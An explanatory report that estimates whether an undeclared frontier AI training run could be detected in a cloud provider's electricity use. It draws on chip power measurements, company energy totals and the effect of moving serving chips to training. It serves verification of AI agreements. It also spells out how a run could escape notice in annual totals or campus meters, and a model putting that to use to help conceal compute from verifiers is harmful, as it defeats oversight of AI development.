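# Can a Frontier AI Training Run Be Hidden in a Cloud Provider's Electricity Use?

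## How a training run becomes an electricity load

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for months and draws as much electricity as a small city. Many of these chips are in the data centers of hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that run very large data centers around the world. Hyperscalers also use their data centers to answer chatbot requests, store files and host other companies' software, all of which takes electricity. If one of these companies trained a large model without declaring it, would its electricity use reveal the training run?

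Whether a training run can be hidden matters most to those who enforce rules on AI. Some laws and proposed treaties start to apply once a run passes a set amount of computation, and such a threshold does little if nobody can detect an undisclosed run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives two tasks to a verifier, the outside party that checks an operator's statements. The verifier has to check that the operator accurately described its declared uses of AI chips and that there were no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for everything that known data centers do and making sure that nobody has hidden data centers.

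A hyperscaler's buildings are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organization finds large AI data centers using permits and satellite images of their cooling equipment. But outsiders often do not know for sure who uses the chips inside, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, describes this difference with two terms from arms control. Completeness means that the verifier has accounted for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that the known chips are doing what their owner declared. An undeclared run in a known cloud data center is a failure of correctness, so finding more buildings would not reveal it.

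### Chips, operations and watts

The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In training, a developer repeatedly feeds data through a model, measures how well it predicts, and adjusts its parameters. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both require vast numbers of simple calculations called floating-point operations, or FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 FLOP.

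Electricity use can be measured as power or as energy. Power is the rate of use at a given moment, in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, in watt-hours. A load of one megawatt (MW, a million watts) that runs for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, and a thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh). Dividing the energy used over a period by the period's length gives the average load in watts.

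NVIDIA rates its H100, the accelerator usually used as a yardstick, at up to 700 watts. A server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, which draw power too. The manufacturer rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), but this is a maximum for designing wiring, and real workloads draw less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from one such server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model, or 0.99 kW per accelerator including the rest of the server. A stress test that pushed the processors and accelerators as hard as possible raised the median only to 8.43 kW.

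That was a single machine, but frontier training links thousands. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) added published measurements from multi-server runs and found that even the heaviest jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rated power. That is about 0.97 kW per accelerator, so 1 kW per H100 is a good round estimate.

A building's total load is its servers' load multiplied by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The excess over 1 goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. According to Epoch AI, Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. For peak demand, Epoch AI assumes a higher PUE, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, partly because cooling needs more power on hot days.

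A data center's advertised size is usually its provisioned power, the most that its electrical equipment and grid connection can supply. Average load is well below that, typically 60–80% of capacity for the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks. A "150 MW data center" might therefore average 90 to 120 MW.

### The example run

The example run is a hypothetical 100-day training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one H100, which is about 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA lists twice that speed, 1,979 trillion, because its figure assumes sparsity. Most training does not use sparsity, a technique for skipping part of the arithmetic. Real runs are slower than the peak because accelerators spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization,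 which is assumed to be 40% for the example run.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 100,000 × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds | about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Power of the servers | 100,000 × 1 kW | 100 MW |
| Power of the facility | 100 MW × PUE of 1.1 | 110 MW |
| Energy | 110 MW × 2,400 hours | 264 GWh |

The example run can be checked against xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity. The example run uses nearly as many H100-hours, 240 million, and 15% less electricity. Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate power. It starts from the H100's 700-watt rating, multiplies by 2.03 for all the other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and losses, then takes three quarters of the result because average draw is lower than peak draw. That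 gives about 1.28 kW per accelerator, compared with 1.1 kW in the example run.

Part of the gap comes from the cluster's network switches and management machines, for which Epoch AI adds 14% to server power. Including these, the example run would draw about 125 MW. The 110 MW figure is therefore somewhat low for H100s, but not by enough to change any conclusion about whether a run of this size would stand out.

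The 40% is harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Over 246 million H100-hours, that works out to 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, or 29% of its 8-bit peak. Both inputs rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so this is only a rough sign that 40% is reasonable.

By late 2026, the example run is no longer among the largest frontier runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. The largest single site it lists by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and the example run would use 9% of that capacity.

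### Newer chips do more with each megawatt

Each generation of accelerators does more computation with the same electricity. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta calculated that a 150 MW site could hold either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 of the newer GB200s, and that the GB200s would train models 1.9 times as fast in total. By these figures, 100,000 H100s need about 139 MW of provisioned power, while enough GB200s to train at the same speed need about 73 MW. Parshall similarly estimates from manufacturers' ratings that a liquid-cooled GB200 server needs roughly half the power per H100-equivalent.

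Power per chip also depends partly on the operator. A GB200 can run at up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for 960 because running each chip slightly slower left room for more chips and raised the site's total training speed by about 11%. An outsider who knows the chip model and the site's load still has to guess the power limit per chip.

NVIDIA specifies a 100 MW site for its next generation, Rubin, with 40,000 accelerators and a peak speed of 160 × 10^18 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. The example run's H100s together peak at 99 × 10^18, so at equal utilization about 62 MW of such a site could do the same work.

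With 8-bit numbers, the Rubin site's peak rises to 700 × 10^18 operations per second, and the same number of operations would need about 14 MW. This assumes 40% utilization, which is probably optimistic at that speed, but 8-bit numbers would certainly reduce the power needed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs already use them.

How many "H100-equivalents" a chip counts as also depends on the number format. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed and Parshall by their 16-bit speed. An H100 counts as one either way, but a Rubin accelerator counts as about four at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits.

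Epoch AI found in 2025 that leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but that the power demand of the largest training runs has still risen 2.2-fold a year because their computation has grown much faster. The largest run of each year is therefore a bigger electrical load than the last. However, more efficient chips reduce the load of a run that only just crosses a fixed legal threshold for computation, which makes such a run harder for a verifier to detect.

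A verifier cannot simply convert a load back into a number of operations, because some operations use more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes two workloads that produce exactly the same power trace, one with few operations that each use a lot of energy and one with many that each use little. If the verifier knows the hardware, a power reading narrows the number of operations to a range, whose width depends on what else the verifier knows about the work.

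### Where to measure, and how often

Someone could observe the example run at three levels. The highest is the company, whose electricity total covers every site it reports on. The next is the campus, a group of data center buildings on one site, usually with a shared grid connection where a single meter can record the whole load. The lowest is the building or a row of racks inside it.

Ardestani and colleagues describe how the lower levels fit together at Meta's 150 MW site. It has five buildings of about 30 MW each. Inside, main switchboards of around 3 MW feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels of up to 197.5 kW that supply the racks. On H100s, the example run would take up nearly all of this site, so it would be practically the only thing running in a given building or row.

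The site has instruments at several of these points, but they belong to the operator, and their readings disagree. The sensors in the racks' power supplies consistently read too high, and Meta's engineers had to correct them against the more accurate sensors in the panels. A verifier who received only the uncorrected rack readings would overestimate the racks' power use even if the operator were hiding nothing.

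Measurements taken near the chips and at the grid connection provide different kinds of evidence. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviews 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads and warns that a measurement at one point does not by itself establish what happens at another. A recorder at the grid connection captures the total load but cannot always show why it changed, because a cut in computing work and a switch to backup power can look the same there. Telemetry, the readings that hardware reports about itself, shows what the chips were doing but not how much power the site took from the grid.

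How often a meter takes readings matters as much as where it is. At the shortest timescale, under a second, power drops each time the accelerators finish computing together and exchange results. This cycle, called the iteration cadence, repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a facility meter needs to take at least two readings a second to detect it.

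That evidence comes from simulated data centers, but a similar pattern has appeared on a real grid. A yearlong record from the American utility Dominion contained a power cycle that repeated every two and a half seconds. It first looked like a grid stability problem but turned out to be data center workloads rising and falling. The type of instrument Dominion used typically reports 30 or 60 readings a second.

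Billing meters record far less often. Parshall notes that about 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which record every 15 minutes or every hour. An hourly reading averages out about 3,600 cycles of the cadence. The readings could still show the outline of the run, a block of about 110 MW that starts one day, continues day and night, and ends 100 days later, but only if the chips were doing little beforehand.

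The example run draws 110 MW while it lasts and uses 264 GWh in total. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 30 MW, which is the most the run can add to a company's average load for one reporting year. If the run were split equally between two reporting years, it would add only 15 MW to each year's average.

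## What share of a provider's electricity one run takes

Hyperscalers publish their electricity use as annual totals, usually in terawatt-hours (1 TWh is 1,000 GWh). A verifier can convert a total to an average load and compare it with the example run's 110 MW.

### Four companies' totals

Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). That is an average load of 4.8 GW. Other published totals for Google cover more than its data centers. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* gives electricity use for the whole company, including offices. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists 44.05 TWh for all energy used by Google's parent company, Alphabet, including natural gas and other fuels.

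These differences are small relative to Google's total use but large next to a training run. The gap between 42 and 43.6 TWh is six times the example run's 264 GWh. Even the rounding in "42 TWh" could hide the run, since the true figure may be up to half a TWh higher or lower. Alphabet also estimates electricity use from floor area for buildings where it has no bill or meter reading.

Microsoft used 37.0 TWh of electricity in the fiscal year ending June 2025, an average of 4.2 GW. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) attributes about 43% of this to data centers that Microsoft owns. Much of the rest presumably went to data centers it leases.

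Meta used 18.4 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that the company's electricity use rose another 35% in 2025. That makes about 24.9 TWh, or an average of 2.8 GW.

Amazon has not published its total electricity use. In October 2026 it promised to publish its energy use every year (Capelouto, *Amazon launches new data center commitments*, 2026), and the first figures are due by October 2027 (Inside the Suits, *Amazon's data centre commitment*, 2026). Until then, outsiders have to infer the total from other numbers, such as water use. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's data centers withdrew about 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, or 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, the data centers used about 79 TWh that year, an average of about 9 GW.

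That inference works only if both water figures cover the same sites, and they may not, because Amazon gives some of its water figures only for facilities it owns and operates. *Amazon's Power Playbook* (2026), by the research firm Cleanview, provides a rough check. It estimates that Amazon has 13.9 GW of data center capacity in operation. An average load of 9 GW would be 65% of that, which is a normal ratio. But Cleanview's data covers the United States in September 2026 and the water figures cover the world in 2025, so 9 GW could still be far off.

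| Company and year | Electricity | Average load | Example run's share of load | Example run's share of the year's energy | 1 GW run's share of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 (inferred from water use) | 79 TWh | 9.0 GW | 1.2% | 0.3% | 11% |
| Google's data centers, 2025 | 42 TWh | 4.8 GW | 2.3% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 4.2 GW | 2.6% | 0.7% | 24% |
| Meta, 2025 | 24.9 TWh | 2.8 GW | 3.9% | 1.1% | 35% |

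The example run's share of the company's energy use for the year is lower than its share of the load because the run lasts only 100 days. All the shares are calculated on the assumption that the run adds to the company's other work without replacing any of it.

### One run against a year of growth

The provider's load also changes during the year. If Google's load grew steadily through 2025, it rose from about 4.1 GW in January to 5.6 GW in December, so the example run's share would have been 2.7% at the start of the year and 2.0% at the end.

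New Project Media reports that Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, which is 45 times the energy of the example run. Their average load grew by 1.35 GW over the year, equivalent to adding the power draw of one example run every 30 days.

To notice the example run in the annual total, a verifier would have to predict Google's growth to within about 2%. Past growth is a poor guide. Google's electricity use rose by 27% in 2024, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). If its data centers had grown at that rate again in 2025, they would have used about 3.6 TWh less than they did, a difference equal to the energy of 14 example runs. An ordinary construction boom is enough to explain that difference.

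A 1 GW run would take up a fifth of Google's average load, but the annual total might not reveal it either. Over 100 days it would use 2.4 TWh, which is 5.7% of Google's electricity for the year and about a fifth of the year's growth. A forecast for 2025 that assumed the previous year's growth rate would have been wrong by 3.6 TWh, which is more than the run would use. The annual total alone therefore cannot rule out even a very large run, and a verifier would need readings over shorter periods or from single sites.

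### Checking the share against chips

Chip counts offer another way to estimate the example run's share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI allows three months after sale for chips to be installed, which leaves about 4 million in operation. The example run uses the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, or 2.5% of those in operation.

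This 2.5% is close to the 2.3% from electricity, but partly by coincidence, because the 2.3% is a share of all Google's electricity and the 2.5% is a share of its AI chips alone. The two would match exactly only if AI used nearly all the electricity. Four million H100-equivalents would draw 4.4 GW at the example run's 1.1 kW each. That is 92% of Google's average load in 2025, or nearly 80% of what the load had probably reached by December. Search, video, email, file storage and most cloud software would have to run on the rest.

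More likely, Google's chips draw less than 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent on average, either because they are more efficient than H100s or because they are not always busy. If efficiency is the reason, a run with as much computation as the example run would draw less than 110 MW at Google, so 2.3% is too high.

The companies' totals don't separate AI from other work. AI is only part of the load, so any run takes a larger share of a company's AI power than of its total power. If AI used three quarters of Google's electricity, a 110 MW run would take 3.1% of the AI load. If AI used half, the run would take 4.6%.

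That second case also shows how much the result depends on hardware. Suppose AI draws 2.4 GW, half of Google's data center load, and the run uses chips as efficient as Google's average. The run would need 2.5% of the AI power, or 60 MW, which is only 1.25% of Google's total data center load.

Worldwide estimates do little to narrow this down. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. If Google's share of that capacity matched its share of the world's chips, it would have 7.5 GW, with an average load of perhaps 4.5 to 6 GW. That load is about what all of Google's data centers drew for all purposes. Either AI already accounts for most of Google's electricity use or Google's chips need much less power than the worldwide average, and we can't tell which from the published totals.

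### How companies divide their chips

Not all of a company's AI chips are available to the people who train its frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table shows the example run's 100,000 H100-equivalents as a share of each estimate.

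| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Example run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5.7% (4.6–8.0%) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 6.3% (3.9–9.9%) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 8.4% (5.8–11.9%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 10.0% (6.1–16.5%) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 16.3% (14.3–18.1%) |

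Google DeepMind, Google's frontier AI lab, has the widest interval because outsiders know little about how Google divides its chips. Google says about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business. That half serves outside customers and also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses, a use that Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. DeepMind shares the other half with older kinds of AI, such as the recommender systems that choose which videos and ads people see. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses somewhat under half of the total.

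The example run would have needed 4% of the about 2.3 million H100-equivalents Meta owned at the end of 2025, and 10% of those its frontier lab was using. Other analysts thought in mid-2025 that Meta split its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems. Meta has since made frontier AI a much higher priority and begun renting chips from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so that split is probably out of date.

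The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The example run's 110 MW is 5.8% of that, nearly the same as its share of OpenAI's chips. But Epoch AI calculated the number of chips mainly from the 1.9 GW, so the two shares don't independently confirm each other. Epoch AI also got a broadly similar chip count from press reports of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing.

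These estimates help a verifier judge what a developer could do, but they are far too coarse to show whether it did a particular run. The interval for DeepMind spans 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 15 times as many as the example run uses. If DeepMind used an extra 100,000 chips for an undeclared run, Epoch AI's estimate would probably not change.

Even an AI lab uses its own chips mostly for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. The example run would have needed 11% or 12% of the research half. In 2024, the last year for which Epoch AI estimated how research computing was divided, most of OpenAI's went to experiments rather than the final training of models.

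### Whose electricity it is

The company that trains a model is often not the company that reports the electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so the electricity for an OpenAI run on Microsoft's machines would appear in Microsoft's total. Hyperscalers also rent from each other. If Meta trained a model on chips in Google's data centers, the run would probably add to Google's total, not Meta's.

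Leased data centers are a smaller problem, at least at Google. Alphabet's total includes the electricity its own equipment uses in them, so it would include what a training run's equipment used there. However, Alphabet accounts separately for emissions from overhead electricity at these sites, which is mainly for cooling.

A verifier can therefore use a company's electricity total as evidence about the machines the company operates. The verifier cannot use it to rule out that the company trained models elsewhere, or to tell which customer was responsible for a load.

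### A worldwide fleet and a single campus

A run too small to notice in a hyperscaler's fleet (the data centers and hardware it owns or leases) would be a large part of the activity of a developer with most of its computing in a few data centers. At the end of 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, had most of its computing in two data centers in Memphis with the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s. The example run would have used 18% of that capacity.

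The first of those data centers had a peak capacity of about 150 MW when xAI trained Grok 3 there. It drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. A load that large matters to the utility, whatever the owner reports. At Google, the same load would be about 3% of the company's average worldwide power use.

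Anthropic was in between. Epoch AI estimated that it was using about 500,000 H100-equivalents on a single Amazon campus in Indiana, and more than half of its computing was elsewhere. The example run would have taken 20% of the campus, 8% of Anthropic's computing and perhaps 1% of Amazon's electricity.

Concentration at one site helps a verifier only while a single developer uses that site. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its first Memphis data center and part of its second to Anthropic. A verifier who still assumed that all the computing in Memphis was xAI's would attribute any large training run Anthropic did there to xAI.

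A hyperscaler's data centers are spread much more widely. Cleanview lists 825 Amazon data centers, built or planned, on 149 campuses in the United States alone. But if an operator put the example run on a single campus, the run would be a large load there, even if it used only a small share of the company's electricity.

### The largest known runs

Epoch AI also estimates the power needed to train individual models. Its highest estimate is 110 MW for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The example run uses the same amount of power.

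The power that Grok 4's training drew is less certain. Epoch AI's estimates of the run's H100-hours and energy imply an average of about 1.26 kW per chip, but EPRI notes that it is unclear how many chips xAI had online at the time. With 100,000 chips, training would have drawn about 126 MW for 102 days. With 200,000, the number xAI later had on the site, it would have drawn 252 MW for 51 days. These loads would be 2.6% and 5.3% of the average for Google's fleet. Either run would use 0.7% of the fleet's energy for the year, so the two could not be told apart from annual totals.

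The hyperscalers' own training runs with published estimates are smaller. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took 22 MW to train, or 1% of the company's average load that year. Its Llama 4 Behemoth, previewed in April 2025, took 43 MW, or 1.5% of the company's 2025 load. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, took 18 MW.

Behemoth is also the newest frontier model on Epoch AI's list, so there is no such estimate for any later run. This is partly because developers now disclose less about their hardware. EPRI judged in August 2025 that no model released by then was likely to have needed substantially more power than Grok 3 or Grok 4.

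### How the share changes over time

S&P Global reports that the electricity use of Google's data centers grew by 38% in 2025. If that rate continued, and the power of the largest frontier runs kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the largest run would use a growing share of the data centers' electricity.

| Years of growth | Largest run | Google's average load | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (2025) | 110 MW | 4.8 GW | 2.3% |
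| 1 | 242 MW | 6.6 GW | 3.7% |
| 2 | 532 MW | 9.1 GW | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1,170 MW | 12.6 GW | 9.3% |

Late 2026 is nearly two years after Grok 3's release, so on this trend the largest run would now draw around 450 MW. No published estimate confirms this. The best recent evidence is the growth of data centers. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year, which fits the trend well. However, a site's capacity only shows how much power a run there could draw, and the owner may use the site for many other things.

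The fleet's growth is harder to test because companies will not publish most of their 2026 totals until 2027. The totals so far suggest that 38% might be too low. Google's growth was up from 27% the year before, and Meta's rose from 20% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. New Energy World's *Big tech counts the energy costs of AI* (2026) also reports 35% growth for Amazon. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and that they planned similar growth for 2026.

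If Google's load grew by 60% a year, the largest run would reach 6% of it after three years instead of 9%. If growth fell back to 27% a year, the run would reach 12%.

In August 2025, EPRI also forecast that the largest runs would each draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's range for 2030 is 4 to 16 GW. The forecasters started from the growth in training computation, about 4.2-fold a year. They divided this by the expected growth in energy efficiency, 33% to 52% a year, and in the length of runs, 10% to 20% a year, because a longer run spreads its energy over more days. This gives power growth of 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year, somewhat faster than the historical trend.

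The power forecast depends heavily on how long runs last. Developers had been lengthening runs by 25% to 50% a year, which limited the power they needed. Many runs now take more than 100 days, and the forecasters doubt that companies will wait much longer for a model while competitors release new ones. But Epoch AI acknowledges that a limit on length could instead slow the growth in computation, in which case power would grow more slowly than forecast.

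If Google's load kept growing by 38% a year, it would reach 24 GW in 2030. A 4 GW run would be 17% of that load, and a 16 GW run would be two thirds. These shares are somewhat too high because EPRI's figures are for peak power and Google's are averages. Still, at the upper end of the forecast, a hyperscaler could hardly fit the largest run into its fleet, let alone hide it. Epoch AI is itself unsure whether anyone could supply that much power by 2030.

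A run of fixed size, by contrast, takes a smaller share as the provider grows. After three years of 38% annual growth in Google's electricity use, a 110 MW load would be 0.9% of the company's average power draw. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, the example run's computation would need 40 MW, or 0.3%.

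## What changes when chips move from serving users to training

The shares worked out so far assume that a training run comes on top of everything else a company does. But a hyperscaler does not need new accelerators to train a model. It can take 100,000 that were answering users' requests and give them a training job instead. Those chips were already drawing power, so the meter records only the difference between their old load and their new one:

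change in load = number of accelerators × (training power − previous power) × PUE

Both power figures are per accelerator and include the accelerator's share of the power used by the rest of the server. For newly installed accelerators, the previous power is zero, so the formula gives the example run's full 110 MW. If the accelerators were already drawing as much power as they do in training, the formula gives zero, and even a perfect meter would show no change in average load. What a verifier can learn from the load therefore depends on how much power the accelerators draw when serving users compared with training.

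### Training and serving on the same hardware

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. They ran three kinds of job on H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado and recorded the power drawn by the accelerators and ordinary processors every 0.1 seconds. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by training the finished model further on a small set of documents. They also served a similar model, Llama 3, sending it coding and conversation prompts at different rates. Each server has four H100s and two processors, with a combined rating of 3.52 kW and an idle draw of about 0.42 kW.

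The serving machine's power rose with the number of prompts per second, then leveled off at about 2.8 kW, 80% of its rating, at 25 prompts a second. The researchers then used the measurements to simulate a year at two data centers, one running training and fine-tuning jobs and the other serving users. Power use peaked at 73% of the rated power in the training center and 80% in the serving center. By these figures, a fully loaded serving machine draws about 9% more power than a training machine, so moving chips from serving to training would lower the load.

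That probably does not hold for frontier training. The fine-tuning jobs gave each accelerator only one example at a time and kept moving data to and from the ordinary processors' memory. The image generator's training stopped repeatedly for long evaluations, and its power on 16 servers swung between about 12 and 48 kW. A developer paying for 100,000 accelerators has good reason to keep them busier than this. The server that Latif and colleagues measured, which drew 78% of its rating while training a language model, is likely a better guide, but the two ratings are not strictly comparable because Latif's covers the whole server, including fans and memory.

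Newer chips show a similar pattern. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured the power draw of two successors to the H100, Nvidia's B200 and B300, with image-recognition models. One model was a transformer, the type of network that language models also use. Training it drew 93% of the B200's rated power, and inference drew 97%. On the B300 the figures were 92% and 95%. The gap was wider with an older type of network, which drew 58% in training and 80% in inference on the B200.

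These were short single runs at the fastest settings, with the images already in the accelerators' memory, so the chips never had to wait for user requests. The results suggest that inference draws at least as much power as training when the chips always have work to do. If serving draws less in practice, it must be because real users don't send enough requests to keep the chips constantly busy.

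### What sets the power of serving

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the accelerator's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts power use at 80–90% of an accelerator's rated power in the first stage and 40–60% in the second. The second stage usually lasts longer, so an accelerator that served one user at a time would draw much less power than one in training.

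Operators avoid this by serving many users in one batch, so that each fetch of the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. Larger batches draw more power. *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses a curve fitted to H100 measurements, in which power rises from 43% of the chip's rated power at very low load to 86% at high load. The midpoint of that rise comes at about 18 simultaneous requests. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) reports the same trend for much larger models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

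Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded 405 serving runs and 1,788 fine-tuning runs on H100s and similar chips. In both kinds of work, however, power rose with the amount of work only until the accelerator reached its limit. Beyond that, extra requests slowed the answers without raising power. Processing 256 requests at a time instead of one also cut the energy per generated token at least 17-fold, so an operator with enough users has a strong incentive to fill its batches.

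But users send requests unevenly, and the operator has to keep the model loaded between them. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days and found that an idle GPU with a program loaded draws far more power than one with no program loaded. An L40S, a smaller Nvidia GPU, drew around 110 watts while it waited and dropped to 35 watts only when the program ended. In a separate test, the power draw had not fallen after 34 minutes of waiting.

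The university's serving jobs spent 61% of their time in this waiting state, compared with 13% for training jobs. University jobs may be a poor guide to a commercial service, so the researchers also replayed request records derived from OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba's Qwen. In those replays, the share of time spent waiting ranged from 14% to 76%, depending on the service.

Wilkins and colleagues combined these effects in a simulated data center with 240 servers, whose requests followed one day of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The data center drew 0.63 MW on average, or 53% of its equipment's total rated power. If training draws 78% of a server's rated power, as in Latif's measurements, serving at 53% draws about 68% as much power as training. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) assumes that serving draws 70% of a server's maximum power,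 with a range of 40% to 90%. At 70%, serving would draw about 90% as much as training.

A ratio of 80% is therefore a reasonable central assumption. None of these studies measured frontier training and a large commercial service on the same machines, so the ratio at a given provider could be well above or below 80%.

### The example run on a 300 MW campus

Suppose a campus with an average load of 300 MW moves 100,000 accelerators from serving users to the example run. If serving drew 80% as much power as training, each accelerator's draw rises from 0.8 kW to 1 kW. With a PUE of 1.1, the campus's load rises by 22 MW, or 7%, for 100 days. The extra 53 GWh is 2% of the campus's electricity use for the year and 0.13% of what Google's data centers used in 2025.

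The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The idle figure is from Latif's server.

| What the chips did before | Previous power per chip | Change in load | Share of campus load | Share of campus's annual energy | Share of Google's annual energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, no model loaded | 0.23 kW | +85 MW | +28% | +7.7% | +0.48% |
| Serving at 40% of the server's rating | 0.51 kW | +54 MW | +18% | +4.9% | +0.31% |
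| Serving at 53% of the rating | 0.68 kW | +35 MW | +12% | +3.2% | +0.20% |
| Serving at 80% of training power | 0.80 kW | +22 MW | +7% | +2.0% | +0.13% |
| Serving at 70% of the rating | 0.89 kW | +12 MW | +4% | +1.1% | +0.07% |
| Serving at full load, 9% above training | 1.09 kW | −10 MW | −3% | −0.9% | −0.06% |

For a company's annual total, the starting point hardly matters. Even the idle case adds less than the possible rounding error in Google's total.

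The size of the rise matters a great deal on the campus. A rise of 85 MW would be hard to miss, if the electrical equipment had the capacity for it. A rise of 22 MW would also be easy to see on a steady load, but it could have many causes. For example, installing 25,000 more accelerators to serve users would produce the same increase.

Lasting rises and drops in power use are also routine where many jobs share a cluster. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a research cluster with 448 older GPUs, where jobs longer than a day took up 70% of the GPU time. Each of these jobs changed the cluster's power use when it started and again when it ended. A verifier who saw such a change on a meter would not know whether a training run had caused it.

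The choice of model for each request also changes the load. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 H100s serving a week of Azure traffic. The operator could change power use by up to 16%, or 1.2 MW, by sending requests to a smaller or larger model. This is a best case because it assumes either model could answer every request. Scaled up to 100,000 accelerators, the change would be 12 MW, more than half of the step in the main example.

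### Where the displaced requests go

The formula covers only the chips that switched from serving users to training. The campus's load also depends on what happens to the requests those chips were handling. If the operator turns the requests away or sends them to another campus, the 22 MW figure is unchanged. If other chips on the same campus take them over, those chips draw more power too.

How much more power the campus draws depends on how it spreads its work. On the power curve in *The 1/W Law*, an H100 draws 62% of its rated power with 16 simultaneous requests and 73% with 32. If 100,000 accelerators each went from 16 requests to 32 by taking over the work of one reassigned chip, they would add about 8 MW, bringing the total increase to 30 MW.

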